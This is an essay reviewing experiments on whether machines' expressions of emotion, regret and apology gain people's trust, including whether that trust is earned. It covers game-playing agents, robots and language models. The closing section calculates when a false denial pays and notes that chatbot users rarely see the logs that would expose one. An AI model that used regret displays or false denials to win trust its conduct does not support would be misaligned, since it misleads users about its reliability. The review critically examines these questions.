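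But the exploitation may have caused the smiles. Stratou and colleagues averaged each player's expressions over the whole game, including the moments after a betrayal, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which came first. In *Emotion or expressivity?*, Lei, Stefanov and Gratch studied a larger collection of recordings of the same kind of game. They found that players smiled more strongly after unexpected outcomes, and that the strength of the smiles was unrelated to whether the outcome was good or bad for the player. A betrayal after several rounds of cooperation is very unexpected, so people may well smile at it.

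*Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas* (Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch, 2017) used one player's reaction to a result to predict the other player's next choice, which follows the order of events more closely. With data from 296 players, a model that used only past actions was right 74.2% of the time. Adding facial movements raised this to 74.4%.

Facial expressions improved predictions more after a defection, but mainly when the face was the victim's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances different kinds of error, the victim's face improved predictions of the exploiter's next move from 0.594 to 0.617. The exploiter's face, where any remorse would appear, improved predictions of the victim's response only from 0.607 to 0.615. Exploiters who smiled were more likely to face retaliation, while victims who smiled were more likely to see their partner return to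 cooperation. Exploiters whose cheeks stayed still were also more likely to face retaliation, which doesn't entirely fit this pattern because raised cheeks are part of a genuine smile.

Hoegen and colleagues then used their model as a simulated opponent and searched for the combination of moves and expressions that would score a player the most points. With a neutral face, the player could score at most 70 out of 100 over ten rounds, defecting four times. With well-chosen expressions, the player could defect eight times and score 90. This suggests that an expressive agent might get away with bad conduct, but Hoegen and colleagues didn't test the plan on real people, and they expect that people would change their strategy if someone treated them this way.

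Smiles during ordinary conversation predict cooperation no more consistently. Danvers and Shiota (2018), in *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond average smiling levels*, studied 123 pairs of strangers who talked and then played a single round of a game. People cooperated more with partners whose smiles had responded to their own. In a 2023 study, *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation*, neither genuine nor synchronized smiles during a ten-minute conversation predicted later cooperation. The setting may matter, since Schug, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Emotional Expressivity as a Signal of Cooperation*, describe earlier research in which genuine smiles were associated with generosity when people shared money with a friend, but not when they were waiting for the experiment to begin.

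### From people to machines

Oudah and Wooders recommend that designers of virtual agents build in real-time emotional feedback, but both players in their experiment were humans with unscripted facial expressions. They leave to future research whether artificial agents that express human-like emotions can encourage trust and cooperation in the same way.

*Comparing Behavior Towards Humans and Virtual Humans in a Social Dilemma* (Hoegen, Stratou and colleagues, 2015) gives some reason to expect a weaker response. It compared 90 people who played each other over webcam with 23 who played an animated character that they knew to be a virtual human. In the round after their partner exploited them, people cooperated 46% of the time with a human and 35% with the character. After mutual cooperation, the figures were 88% and 53%. However, the character always defected in the second round and played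 tit-for-tat from then on, while the human partners chose freely. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of playing against a machine from the effect of playing against that strategy.

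## Scripted expressions from computer players

Researchers can separate the effect of a partner's expressions from the effect of its moves by giving two computer players the same rule for choosing moves but different expressions. If people cooperate more with one of them, the expressions must be the reason.

*Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents* (de Melo, Zheng and Gratch, 2009) describes an early version of this, in which 28 people each played 25 rounds against each of two animated characters. Both characters chose at random for five rounds and then played tit-for-tat. One kept a blank face. The other looked grateful after mutual cooperation, remorseful after exploiting the person, and usually distressed, reproachful or angry after the remaining outcomes. People cooperated in 66% of rounds with the expressive character and 52% with the blank one.

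No money was at stake. Everyone met both characters, in random order, so some people may have guessed what the experiment was about. The expressive character showed five emotions, so the result can't separate the effect of remorse from that of anger. People found this character more human-like but didn't rate it as significantly more considerate of their welfare.

Later experiments by de Melo and co-authors mostly compared the two patterns of expression from the 40-person experiment. A partner with a cooperative face shows joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the person, and a partner with a competitive face does the reverse.

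Two computer players that follow the same rule can still make different moves. Tit-for-tat copies the person's last move, so people who cooperate more get more cooperation back, and a small early response to a face can grow over the game. Tit-for-tat also happens to make an expression of regret truthful, because a player that has just exploited someone always cooperates in the next round, copying that person's cooperation. People who forgave a regretful face therefore got the better treatment they might have hoped for. Their extra trust did them no harm, but it was still unearned, since a partner that looked pleased with itself would have cooperated too.

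### Generous and extortionate partners

de Melo and Terada used a partner whose regret was less reliable. They recruited 321 people in the United States, who each played 20 rounds against one partner. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points each and mutual defection 3. A player who exploited the other got 7 and left them with 2. The points became tickets for a $30 lottery.

Participants believed that their partner was another participant, but a computer script chose every move. Some faced a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection only mildly. Others faced an extortionate one, which cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the person while keeping most of the gains. The two scripts had these chances of cooperating:

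| Previous round | Generous partner | Extortionate partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (first round) | 100% | 0% |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 69% |
| Only the partner defected | 100% | 54% |
| Only the person defected | 18% | 0% |
| Both defected | 36% | 0% |

Over a long game, a person scores more by always cooperating than by always defecting, whichever partner they have. With the generous partner, they average 5 points a round if they always cooperate and about 4.2 if they always defect. With the extortionate partner, the averages are about 3.9 and 3. The extortionate partner scores much more than a person who always cooperates with it, averaging 5.7 points a round, but a person who cares only about their own points still has slightly more reason to cooperate with it than with the generous partner.

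People cooperated about 31 percentage points more with the generous partner, perhaps because they wanted to return good treatment or refused to reward bad treatment. The partner's expressions changed cooperation by about 10 points. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in behaviour a factor accounts for, was 0.225 for strategy and 0.024 for emotion.

Expressions had a clear effect on cooperation with the generous partner and no detectable effect with the extortionist. The published tests imply that the gap in cooperation between cooperative and competitive faces was roughly 15 points for the generous partner and 4 points for the extortionist. The difference between those gaps was not quite significant in the standard test (p = 0.068). A second test by de Melo and Terada was highly significant, but it compared cooperation with the generous, cooperative-faced partner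 to cooperation with the other three kinds. Two of those three were extortionists, with whom people cooperated much less anyway, so this test would probably have been significant even if faces worked equally well for both strategies.

After the game, participants rated how genuine their partner's emotions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.94 for generous partners and 3.98 for extortionists. The difference came from the cooperative faces, since competitive faces seemed equally genuine with either strategy.

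People had good reason to doubt a regretful extortionist. The generous partner defects only after the person has defected, so its regret follows a retaliation, and it always cooperates in the round after exploiting someone. The extortionist often defects without provocation, shows regret, and then defects again 46% of the time. A system that keeps failing and apologising is much more like the extortionist. The best estimate is that cooperative faces gained the extortionist very little, but the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so a useful gain is still possible.

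The study also cannot show how much of the effect came from cooperative faces encouraging people and how much from competitive faces putting them off, because no partner was expressionless. De Melo and Terada found no significant change in the effect of emotion over the 20 rounds.

They also asked participants before each new round how likely the partner was to cooperate. These expectations statistically accounted for a little over half of the effect of expressions on cooperation, which fits the theory that people use faces to predict behaviour. But the generous partner responded to what participants did. Someone who cooperated more for any reason would have seen more cooperation in return and come to expect it, so the expectations may partly result from cooperating.

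### Against an expressionless partner

De Melo and colleagues published the larger experiment, with 711 people, in 2021. It used the same two strategies and added a partner with a neutral face. People cooperated more with a partner that smiled and showed regret at the right moments than with the neutral one (p = 0.019). They did not cooperate significantly less with a partner that showed competitive expressions than with the neutral one.

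*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, a later paper by de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), gives further figures from this experiment. In the last round against a generous partner, 64% of people cooperated if the partner had a cooperative face, 43% if it had a neutral one and 48% if it had a competitive one. A purely self-interested player would defect in the last round whatever they thought of the partner, because there are no later rounds to protect. The gap therefore suggests that expressions do more than change how much people expect to gain from future cooperation. They may create goodwill, or people may like to cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate.

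Participants also received information about the partner's reputation, supposedly based on a questionnaire, and rated that reputation before and after the game. Extortionists who started with a good reputation kept it if they showed cooperative emotion. Generous partners who started with a bad reputation fully repaired it only if they also showed cooperative emotion.

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a face can protect a badly behaved partner, and it concerns what people thought rather than what they did. I'd treat the exact pattern with caution, because it comes from separate tests on 18 groups of about 40 people. A firmer result is that, averaged across all strategies and starting reputations, partners with cooperative faces ended with better reputations than partners with competitive ones.

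### When people think the partner is a program

In all of these 2020 and 2021 studies, participants had reason to think a human was behind the face. A few experiments kept the moves and expressions the same and varied only what participants believed about the partner.

de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, recruited 126 people at a business school for 20 rounds against a tit-for-tat player that opened with a defection. They told some participants that they were playing "a computer program that was designed to make decisions just like other people". They told the rest that the face was the avatar of another player, and ran a server that kept participants in step with each other to make this believable.

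When people thought they were playing a human, they cooperated in 73% of rounds if the face was cooperative and 55% if it was competitive. With a program, the figures were 64% and 54%. Only the first gap was significant, and de Melo and colleagues concluded that people are biased against expressive programs. But they also tested whether the two gaps differed, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.486). The gaps differ by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so the real effect of expressions could easily be as large for programs as for humans.

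The analysis also left out 42 people who never saw both of the partner's expressions. The expressions people saw depended on how they played, so this removed some kinds of player more than others. However, de Melo and colleagues say that including everyone gives the same pattern.

*The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, a companion paper by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, reports this experiment again and adds a negotiation in which 72 people played a seller agreeing the price, warranty and service contract for a batch of phones. The buyer made the same offers to everyone and looked either angry or neutral. Sellers who thought the buyer was human gave up 287 points when the buyer looked angry and 102 when the buyer looked neutral, while those who thought it was a program gave up 167 and 157.

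Here, people's belief about whether the buyer was a human or a program probably did matter. The difference between the two effects is about 176 points, a little more than twice its standard error. But only 12 people seem to have faced an angry buyer they thought was human, and anger in a negotiation works differently from regret. Anger suggests that the buyer is close to walking away, and people may not have believed that a program would walk away.

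de Melo and colleagues think people put less effort into working out what a program wants. They cite a brain-imaging experiment in which a region associated with inferring other people's thoughts became active when participants played rock-paper-scissors against a human but not when they played against a computer following a fixed rule. If people infer a partner's goals from its expressions, making less effort to do so would weaken the effect.

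Two larger experiments disagree about which expressions are affected. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018), 281 people played three rounds against each of 18 partners, half supposedly controlled by humans and half by algorithms. The software made each person's first two choices to ensure that they saw the important expressions, so people chose for themselves only in the third round. Overall, they cooperated most with cooperative faces and least with competitive ones. They also cooperated more with supposed humans than with algorithms, except when the face was competitive.

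de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan and told them that they would play either another participant or an "autonomous machine". The partner always played tit-for-tat for 20 rounds, after an opening defection, and its face was typical of one country or the other. When the face looked foreign, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with humans and 34% with machines. This gap appeared with neutral and competitive faces but not with cooperative ones. When the face looked local, there was no detectable gap at all.

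The table shows whether people cooperated more with a supposed human than with a program or machine showing the same face.

| Experiment | Cooperative face | Neutral face | Competitive face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business school | 9 points more | Not used | 1 point more |
| 18 partners | More | More | No difference |
| Two countries, foreign face | No detectable difference | More | More |
| Two countries, local face | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

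Differences in design could explain some of this disagreement. In the experiment with 18 partners, people met humans and algorithms in the same session, which made it easy to compare the two, and they made one free choice with each partner. In the two-country experiment, people met one partner and had 20 rounds to learn how it behaved, so the label might have mattered less. The descriptions of the computer players also varied, from a program designed to decide "just like other people" to an autonomous machine. Chance may explain the rest, since the result for foreign faces was only moderately significant (p = 0.032) and didn't recur with local ones.

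The two-country experiment is more useful for judging whether expressions help at all, because it had neutral faces and many participants. Cooperative faces beat neutral ones by about 7 points with foreign-looking partners and 8 with local-looking ones. Neither gap was significant by itself, which led de Melo and Terada to describe the advantage as only a trend. Averaged across the two halves, though, the gap is about 7.5 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. This average includes both supposed humans and supposed machines. (The paper also prints an enormous test result for emotion with local faces, which must be a misprint, since the averages are almost the same as for foreign ones.)

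People still respond to a machine's expressions when they are told it is a machine, though it is uncertain whether being told weakens the response. Participants in these experiments were not told that a designer had chosen when the machine would smile or look sorry. That fact should make them discount a display of regret, but people who are told only that they face a "computer program" have to work it out for themselves.

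### A robot that did worse with emotions

Every experiment so far in this section came from a team that included de Melo, and most used very similar games and expressions. Becker, Rueda and colleagues tested a physical robot at the University of Hamburg and got the opposite result (*The Emotional Dilemma*, 2023).

Each participant played 16 rounds against NICO, a humanoid robot with a face lit from behind by LEDs. In every round, the person and the robot each entrusted between one and ten coins to the other. Each then either kept the coins they had received or returned them, in which case their owner got back double. The number of coins a person entrusted was a behavioural measure of trust, and whether they returned the robot's coins was a measure of cooperation. The robot returned the person's coins in every round except the eighth.

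For 20 of the 41 people in the analysis, the robot looked and sounded happy or sad. It might say "Hooray!" if the person returned its coins and "Owww" if the person kept them. For the other 21, it spoke and gestured neutrally. People entrusted an average of 6.38 coins to the emotional robot and 6.88 to the neutral one. They returned the emotional robot's coins 71% of the time, compared with 82% for the neutral robot.

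Both differences were significant in the published tests, but Becker and colleagues seem to have analyzed about 650 choices as if each came from a different person. The standard deviation for cooperation with the emotional robot was 0.45, which is what individual yes-or-no choices would produce. Averaging each person's choices first would normally have made it smaller. With only 41 people, the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.015 and 0.001 suggest.

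This robot's emotions also give a reason to expect a different result. They depended on what the person did, so the robot never showed regret about its own conduct. Under the rule Becker and colleagues describe, it would have looked happy if someone returned its coins in round eight while it kept theirs. Showing joy after exploiting someone is what makes a face competitive. In other rounds, the robot looked sad when people kept its coins, which was closer to a reproach than an apology.

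Becker and colleagues suggest that the emotional robot made people anxious and that this lowered their trust. People did report more anxiety with it (1.95 on average, compared with 1.44). But across all participants, anxiety was almost uncorrelated with the number of coins entrusted (−0.03), so something else probably explains the lower trust. People may have found the robot less predictable, or the public leaderboard may have encouraged them to treat a lively opponent as a rival.

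After round eight, both versions of the robot said that perhaps they had tried too hard to maximise their coins and should not do that again. In the next round, the average number of coins people entrusted to the neutral robot fell from 7.95 to 6.00. Becker and colleagues report no significant fall for the emotional robot and suggest that emotional robots might cope better with a breach of trust. That would mean people forgive a robot more readily when it expresses emotion. But people already trusted the emotional robot less, and a significant fall in one group of about 20 doesn't establish that the other group reacted differently. The experiment also couldn't test whether emotion made the apology more effective, since both robots used the same words.

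Other work with robots has had mixed results. Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, found that people made higher offers to a robot with an emotional face in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a humanoid robot's expressions encouraged cooperation, and another in which it made no difference whether the robot looked sad or angry.

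The best emotion to show also depends on the game. *Emotion expression and cooperation under collective risks* (de Melo, Santos and Terada, 2023) found that anger led people to contribute more than joy did in group investment games. A designer therefore can't assume that a friendly robot will gain more cooperation than a neutral one.

### Partners and players built on language models

The computer players in these experiments followed short scripts and could not hold a conversation, but the partners in newer experiments can. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that people who could exchange messages with an AI partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated with it at least as much as with a human. The two needed a chance to agree on a plan, and the AI then had to act as it had said it would. A single exchange was enough, even without emotional language or a human-like appearance.

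When people could send messages in every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a human and to always cooperate against the AI. Someone who always cooperates forgives every defection, even if the partner shows no regret. This did little harm with a partner that kept its word, but it would make people easy to exploit if the partner stopped.

Conduct also matters in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Agents built on large language models overcame it when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. An expressive face may therefore add less when a partner can explain itself and then behaves as promised than it did when the partner followed a silent script. *Playing Against the Machine* leaves open what would happen if the AI were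 more emotional.

Language models can also take the human's place in these games, as they might when negotiating on someone's behalf. In 2026, de Melo and colleagues gave AI models the game from the 711-person experiment, with uncaptioned pictures of the partner's face. They told the models that the partner was a participant from an online pool. The faces influenced all three older models. The effect of emotion was 0.012 for Claude 3.5, 0.030 for GPT-4o and 0.114 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.015 for people on the same measure.

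Among three later models that reason before answering, only Gemini 3 showed a significant overall effect of expressions (0.039). Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 mostly responded to the partner's strategy and reputation. Expressions still changed how much cooperation the later models as a group expected from the partner, but these two models gave those expectations less weight when choosing. In one game against an extortionist, Claude 4.6 wrote that the partner's sad expression suggested genuine remorse, and then defected to show that it would not tolerate exploitation.

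Reasoning may not be the cause, because the later models also differ from the older ones in their training. De Melo and colleagues asked the later models to explain every decision, but didn't ask this of the older models in the main runs. Having to justify a choice could itself make a model rely more on the partner's record and less on the partner's face. The same might be true of people, but none of the human experiments in this section compared participants who had to explain their choices with those who didn't.

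## Machines that make mistakes and then show regret

A robot that brings the wrong brick gains nothing at the person's expense, unlike a player who defects in a game. The person has little reason to wonder whether it meant to help, but needs to know whether it will bring the right brick next time. At best, an apology shows that the machine has detected its mistake, which is useful if it can then correct it.

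### A robot dog that asks for a second chance

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. In each task it first succeeded and showed a glad face, and later failed. It then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

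| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | Not measured separately |
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face, apology and request | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The failed delivery lowered trust in the robot by 19.5 points, and 8.6 of those points (44%) returned after the apology. In the counting task, trust fell by 20.1 points, and 7.7 of those (38%) returned.

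Every student saw the sad face and heard the apology and the request. Without a comparison group whose robot failed and then did nothing, there is no way to tell how much of the recovery the display caused. The students' annoyance may have worn off, or they may have softened their answers when asked the same questions again. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even with that comparison group, the study couldn't have separated the effect of the sad face from that of the words, because the robot always used them together.

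Ratings recovered very unevenly across the questionnaire items. Ratings of whether the robot met the task's needs fell furthest, from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery and from 81 to 42 after the failed count. Naderi and colleagues also grouped the items into three sets. In the delivery task, ratings of warmth and communication fell to the mid-60s and then rose to the high 70s, higher than before the students met the robot. Ratings of competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. Ratings of autonomy and decision-making changed least.

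So the students seem to have liked the apology without concluding much from it about the robot's ability. But being friendly, supportive and pleasant counts as part of trust on the questionnaire. If the overall score averages all the items, an apology can raise it without making anyone more willing to depend on the robot.

Naderi and colleagues also asked a question closer to reliance, which was whether the students would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After the first failure, 27 students (90%) said yes, but only 19 (63%) did after the second. Those who had given up on the robot pointed to its two errors in two simple tasks, while some who would still try again said that the apology justified it. It is unclear whether fewer students would have given the robot another chance if it had failed twice without apologizing.

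The apology didn't work on everyone. Among the five students with the least favourable attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology, and several of them said they would rather have immediate action on a building site. The apology didn't raise trust among the five most favourable students either. Groups of five are too small for a firm conclusion, but the preference for action raises the question of whether regret adds anything to an explanation or a correction.

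### Regret, explanation and putting things right

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) tested expressions of regret and explanations, both separately and together. In a shooting game, 66 participants made their way back to base with a robot companion that advised them when to take shelter. In its second piece of advice, the robot wrongly reported no enemies, and then one appeared and started shouting. The robot later admitted to all participants, in a computerised voice, that its advice had been wrong. One group also heard "I am really sorry". Another heard that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which had misled the robot. A third group heard both, and a fourth heard only the admission.

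On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the mistake and rose to 4.44 after the robot spoke. The rise was statistically significant only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation (p < 0.001). It just missed significance with regret alone (p = 0.056), and the evidence was weaker for an explanation alone (p = 0.142) or the bare admission (p = 0.199). Kox and colleagues concluded that regret was crucial.

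However, the group that heard both regret and an explanation had more trust to regain. Before the robot said anything about its mistake, this group had already lost significantly more trust than the groups that would hear only one of the two. Everyone had been through the same events, so this difference must be due to chance, and a group that scores unusually low by chance tends to score higher later. By the end, the groups no longer differed significantly, and average trust was higher among people who had heard the bare admission than among those who had heard the full apology. Regret and explanation also had no detectable effect on how willing people said they were to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

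Unlike regret, an explanation can show people when to trust the robot. Someone who knows that captured weapons fool the robot can ignore its all-clear when enemies might be carrying them, and rely on it otherwise. Some participants found the explanation reassuring, while others felt uneasy on learning that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities, which may have been the better response.

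People may also forgive a machine that explains itself without expressing any regret. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a refusal instead of a mistake. The 38 participants fought fires in a computer game alongside a robot. Halfway through the game, they called the robot and it didn't come. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. Half a minute later it was available again, and it behaved the same way towards everyone for the rest of the game.

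| Average trust out of 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Players who heard the explanation regained nearly all of their lost trust. Those who heard "I'm busy" regained about half, even though the robot gave no apology or explanation and showed no sad face. That share is slightly larger than the share regained after the robot dog's apology, although Webb's players had also seen the robot do more good work in the meantime. Trust can evidently recover a good deal without a display of regret, so the missing comparison in the study by Naderi and colleagues matters a lot.

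The benefit of explaining is less certain than the final scores suggest. "I'm busy" is curt, so almost any fuller answer might have done better. On a longer trust questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game, scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and 5.79 in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues note that only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant, but the two falls were almost the same size.

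*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) came closer to comparing an apology with better performance. In the experiment, 54 people solved shape puzzles with a one-armed robot that made three mistakes. After one mistake, it carried on in silence. After another, it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes. After a third, it said what had gone wrong, apologised and fixed the mistake itself. Everyone experienced all three responses, in varying orders.

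When the robot failed to grip a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it much more after either apology than after silence. The difference between the two apologies was not significant (p = 0.15 for failed grips and 0.49 for misplaced pieces). People were rating how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, so warmth can't explain this result. A robot that apologised and left the work to its partner kept nearly as much trust as one that fixed its own mistakes.

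This looks like unearned trust, but the vague apology was also useful. People learned from it that something was wrong and that they should step in, whereas some felt lost when the robot stayed silent. A robot that gave the same instruction without apologising might have worked just as well. In the third kind of mistake, the robot froze for 15 seconds and people had nothing to fix. Neither apology made a detectable difference there, which supports this reading.

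None of these three experiments used a sad face, so they can't show what a face adds to words. They suggest that some of a spoken apology's effect comes from the information given with it.

Performance probably still matters most for trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites pooled research in which trust correlated at 0.60 with a robot's reliability and 0.45 with its warmth. The paper gives the same figure and margin of error for communication and transparency, so 0.45 may be a single estimate for a broad category. Even so, a correlation of that size suggests a likeable robot could gain trust that its reliability doesn't support.

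### When the mistakes continue

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan studied repeated failures by a robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and a person checked each serial number against a screen. In one experiment with 240 people, the robot made three mistakes and offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise after each. None of these responses had fully restored its trustworthiness by the end, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), a news report on the study.

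Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that people's views of the robot's ability and integrity never fully recovered, and that denials were the least effective response. The experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show whether an apology worked after the first mistake and then stopped working. Esterwood reports that in a related experiment, which measured trust after each mistake, the robot's attempts to repair trust made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

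Robert summed up the result as "three strikes and you're out". But a robot that brings the wrong box three times in ten shouldn't seem as capable as it did before its first mistake, so people were right to rate it lower. The test for unearned trust is whether people trust the robot more than one that made the same mistakes and said nothing, not whether their trust fully recovers.

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) recruited 400 people online and divided them equally between robots that apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better, said nothing or made no mistakes. Before starting, participants rated how capable of feelings they thought the robot was.

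Apologies worked better on people who credited the robot with feelings. For each extra point people gave the robot on that rating, their trust fell by 0.44 points less after a mistake if it apologised and by 0.15 points less if it said nothing. The difference was significant (p = 0.025), and there was no clear sign that the pattern changed between the first mistake and the third. This is consistent with the "three strikes" result, because an apology can limit the loss of trust each time without ever restoring all of it.

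The experiment gives better evidence of who responds to apologies than of how much apologies help on average. It also leaves some doubt about whether people were responding to remorse. When the robot falsely insisted that it had picked the right box, people again kept more trust the more they credited it with feelings, by 0.32 points for each point on the rating. That figure didn't differ significantly from the one for apologies, even though the denial expressed no regret. People who think a robot can feel may simply be more likely to believe what it tells them.

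Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make robots' apologies more effective by encouraging people to see the robots as having feelings, for instance by giving them a friendly manner. They warn that this could be deceptive, and that a good apology from a robot that can't do the job would lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. A sad face might make a robot seem more capable of feeling, but Esterwood and Robert didn't test one.

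People who trust easily may be especially open to influence from a machine's displays of regret. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found in *Would You Trust Me Now?* that participants with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to a robot's apologies.

Robots' attempts to repair trust have a small effect on average. In 2025, Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some form of trust repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). The average could still hide a larger effect on people who believe that robots have feelings.

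Newer work may not fill the gap left by Naderi and colleagues. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) proposes an experiment comparing a humorous apology with an ordinary one after a robot's mistake. Every participant will hear one or the other, so the experiment may show which style people prefer but not whether either is better than no apology.

### Human-like advisers whose advice gets worse

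A machine might also keep people's trust by seeming human, whether or not it apologises. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, and the difference was larger when people faced more uncertainty. de Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience, but the extra trust is unearned where the advice is equally bad.

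When the researchers gave the advisers human-like ways of repairing trust, the differences between the advisers largely disappeared. This may be because an apology affects trust in a plain computer the way a human appearance affects trust in an avatar. If so, designers could get the effect without a realistic face.

A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found much less evidence of resilient trust. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and made a final choice. The advisers' accuracy fell in steps from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust fell differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

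This doesn't rule out the original effect. If the words were spread evenly, each adviser gave only about six recommendations at each level of accuracy, which isn't many for detecting a difference in how quickly trust fades. An adviser that is always wrong may also be too obviously bad for its appearance to matter. Still, the disagreement makes the 2016 result a weak basis for predicting how people will treat a human-like machine in a new setting.

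Broader reviews are also inconclusive. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies in which making robots more human-like had a medium positive effect on trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews fewer experiments and finds mixed results, including several with no effect or an effect only under certain conditions.

Part of the explanation may be that appearance changes what people say about a machine more than how they use it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) compared an automated adviser pictured as a humanoid robot with one pictured as a camera eye. The underlying theory predicted that people might rate the humanoid as more trustworthy but would be no better at judging when to use its advice, because a picture contains no information about reliability. As the title indicates,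 meaningful communication improved that judgement but a human-like appearance didn't.

Few of these studies varied emotional expression alone, as distinct from human-like appearance. *Talking body* mentions one that did, in which a "smiling voice" increased trust and sustained it despite evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy. This is close to the effect in question, but the voice expressed cheerfulness rather than regret.

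People sometimes follow a bad adviser even when it shows no regret. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions under uncertainty and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its advice was random. People still often reversed their decisions when it disagreed, and they trusted it modestly more when it interacted with them in a human-like way.

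## Machines that lie, break promises or withhold information

After a machine makes an honest mistake, people have to judge whether it can do the job, but after it lies, they also have to judge whether to believe what it says next, including any apology. In dealings between people, a guilty person can often do better by falsely denying everything.

### What a false denial costs

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire the accountant described earlier. When she was accused of not knowing the tax code, the average rating was 4.56 if she apologised and 4.22 if she denied it. When she was accused of misfiling deliberately, the average was 3.57 if she apologised and 4.45 if she denied it.

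Those students never learned whether she was guilty. In a second experiment, another 444 students read an official ruling on the case before giving their ratings. These were the averages when the ruling went against her:

| Accusation and response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance, apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate misfiling, apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
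| Deliberate misfiling, denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Sebo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people trust someone less when her denial is exposed as a lie than when she apologises. That holds for hiring, but students gave someone who had cheated deliberately about the same integrity rating whether she had confessed or lied about it. Kim and colleagues worried that the penalty for lying was too small to discourage it.

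The two experiments give a rough idea of when a lie pays. Suppose the accountant misfiled on purpose and cares only about getting the job. A denial gains her 0.88 points if the truth stays hidden and costs her 1.25 if it comes out. If *q* is the chance of exposure, denying pays when

0.88(1 − *q*) > 1.25*q*, or *q* < 41%.

This combines two different groups of students, so the exact figure means little. But chatbot users rarely see the logs that would expose a false denial, so the chance of exposure could easily be lower.

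Denying an honest mistake is riskier. Once the ruling came out, students thought the accountant who had lied about her ignorance had no more integrity than the one who had cheated on purpose. Similarly, if a chatbot insists that an article it invented exists and the user checks, the denial may turn a competence violation into an integrity violation.

*Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al., 2017) found that a company accused of corruption did more to repair trust by denying the accusation than by apologising, despite strong evidence of its guilt.

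### A robot that breaks its promise

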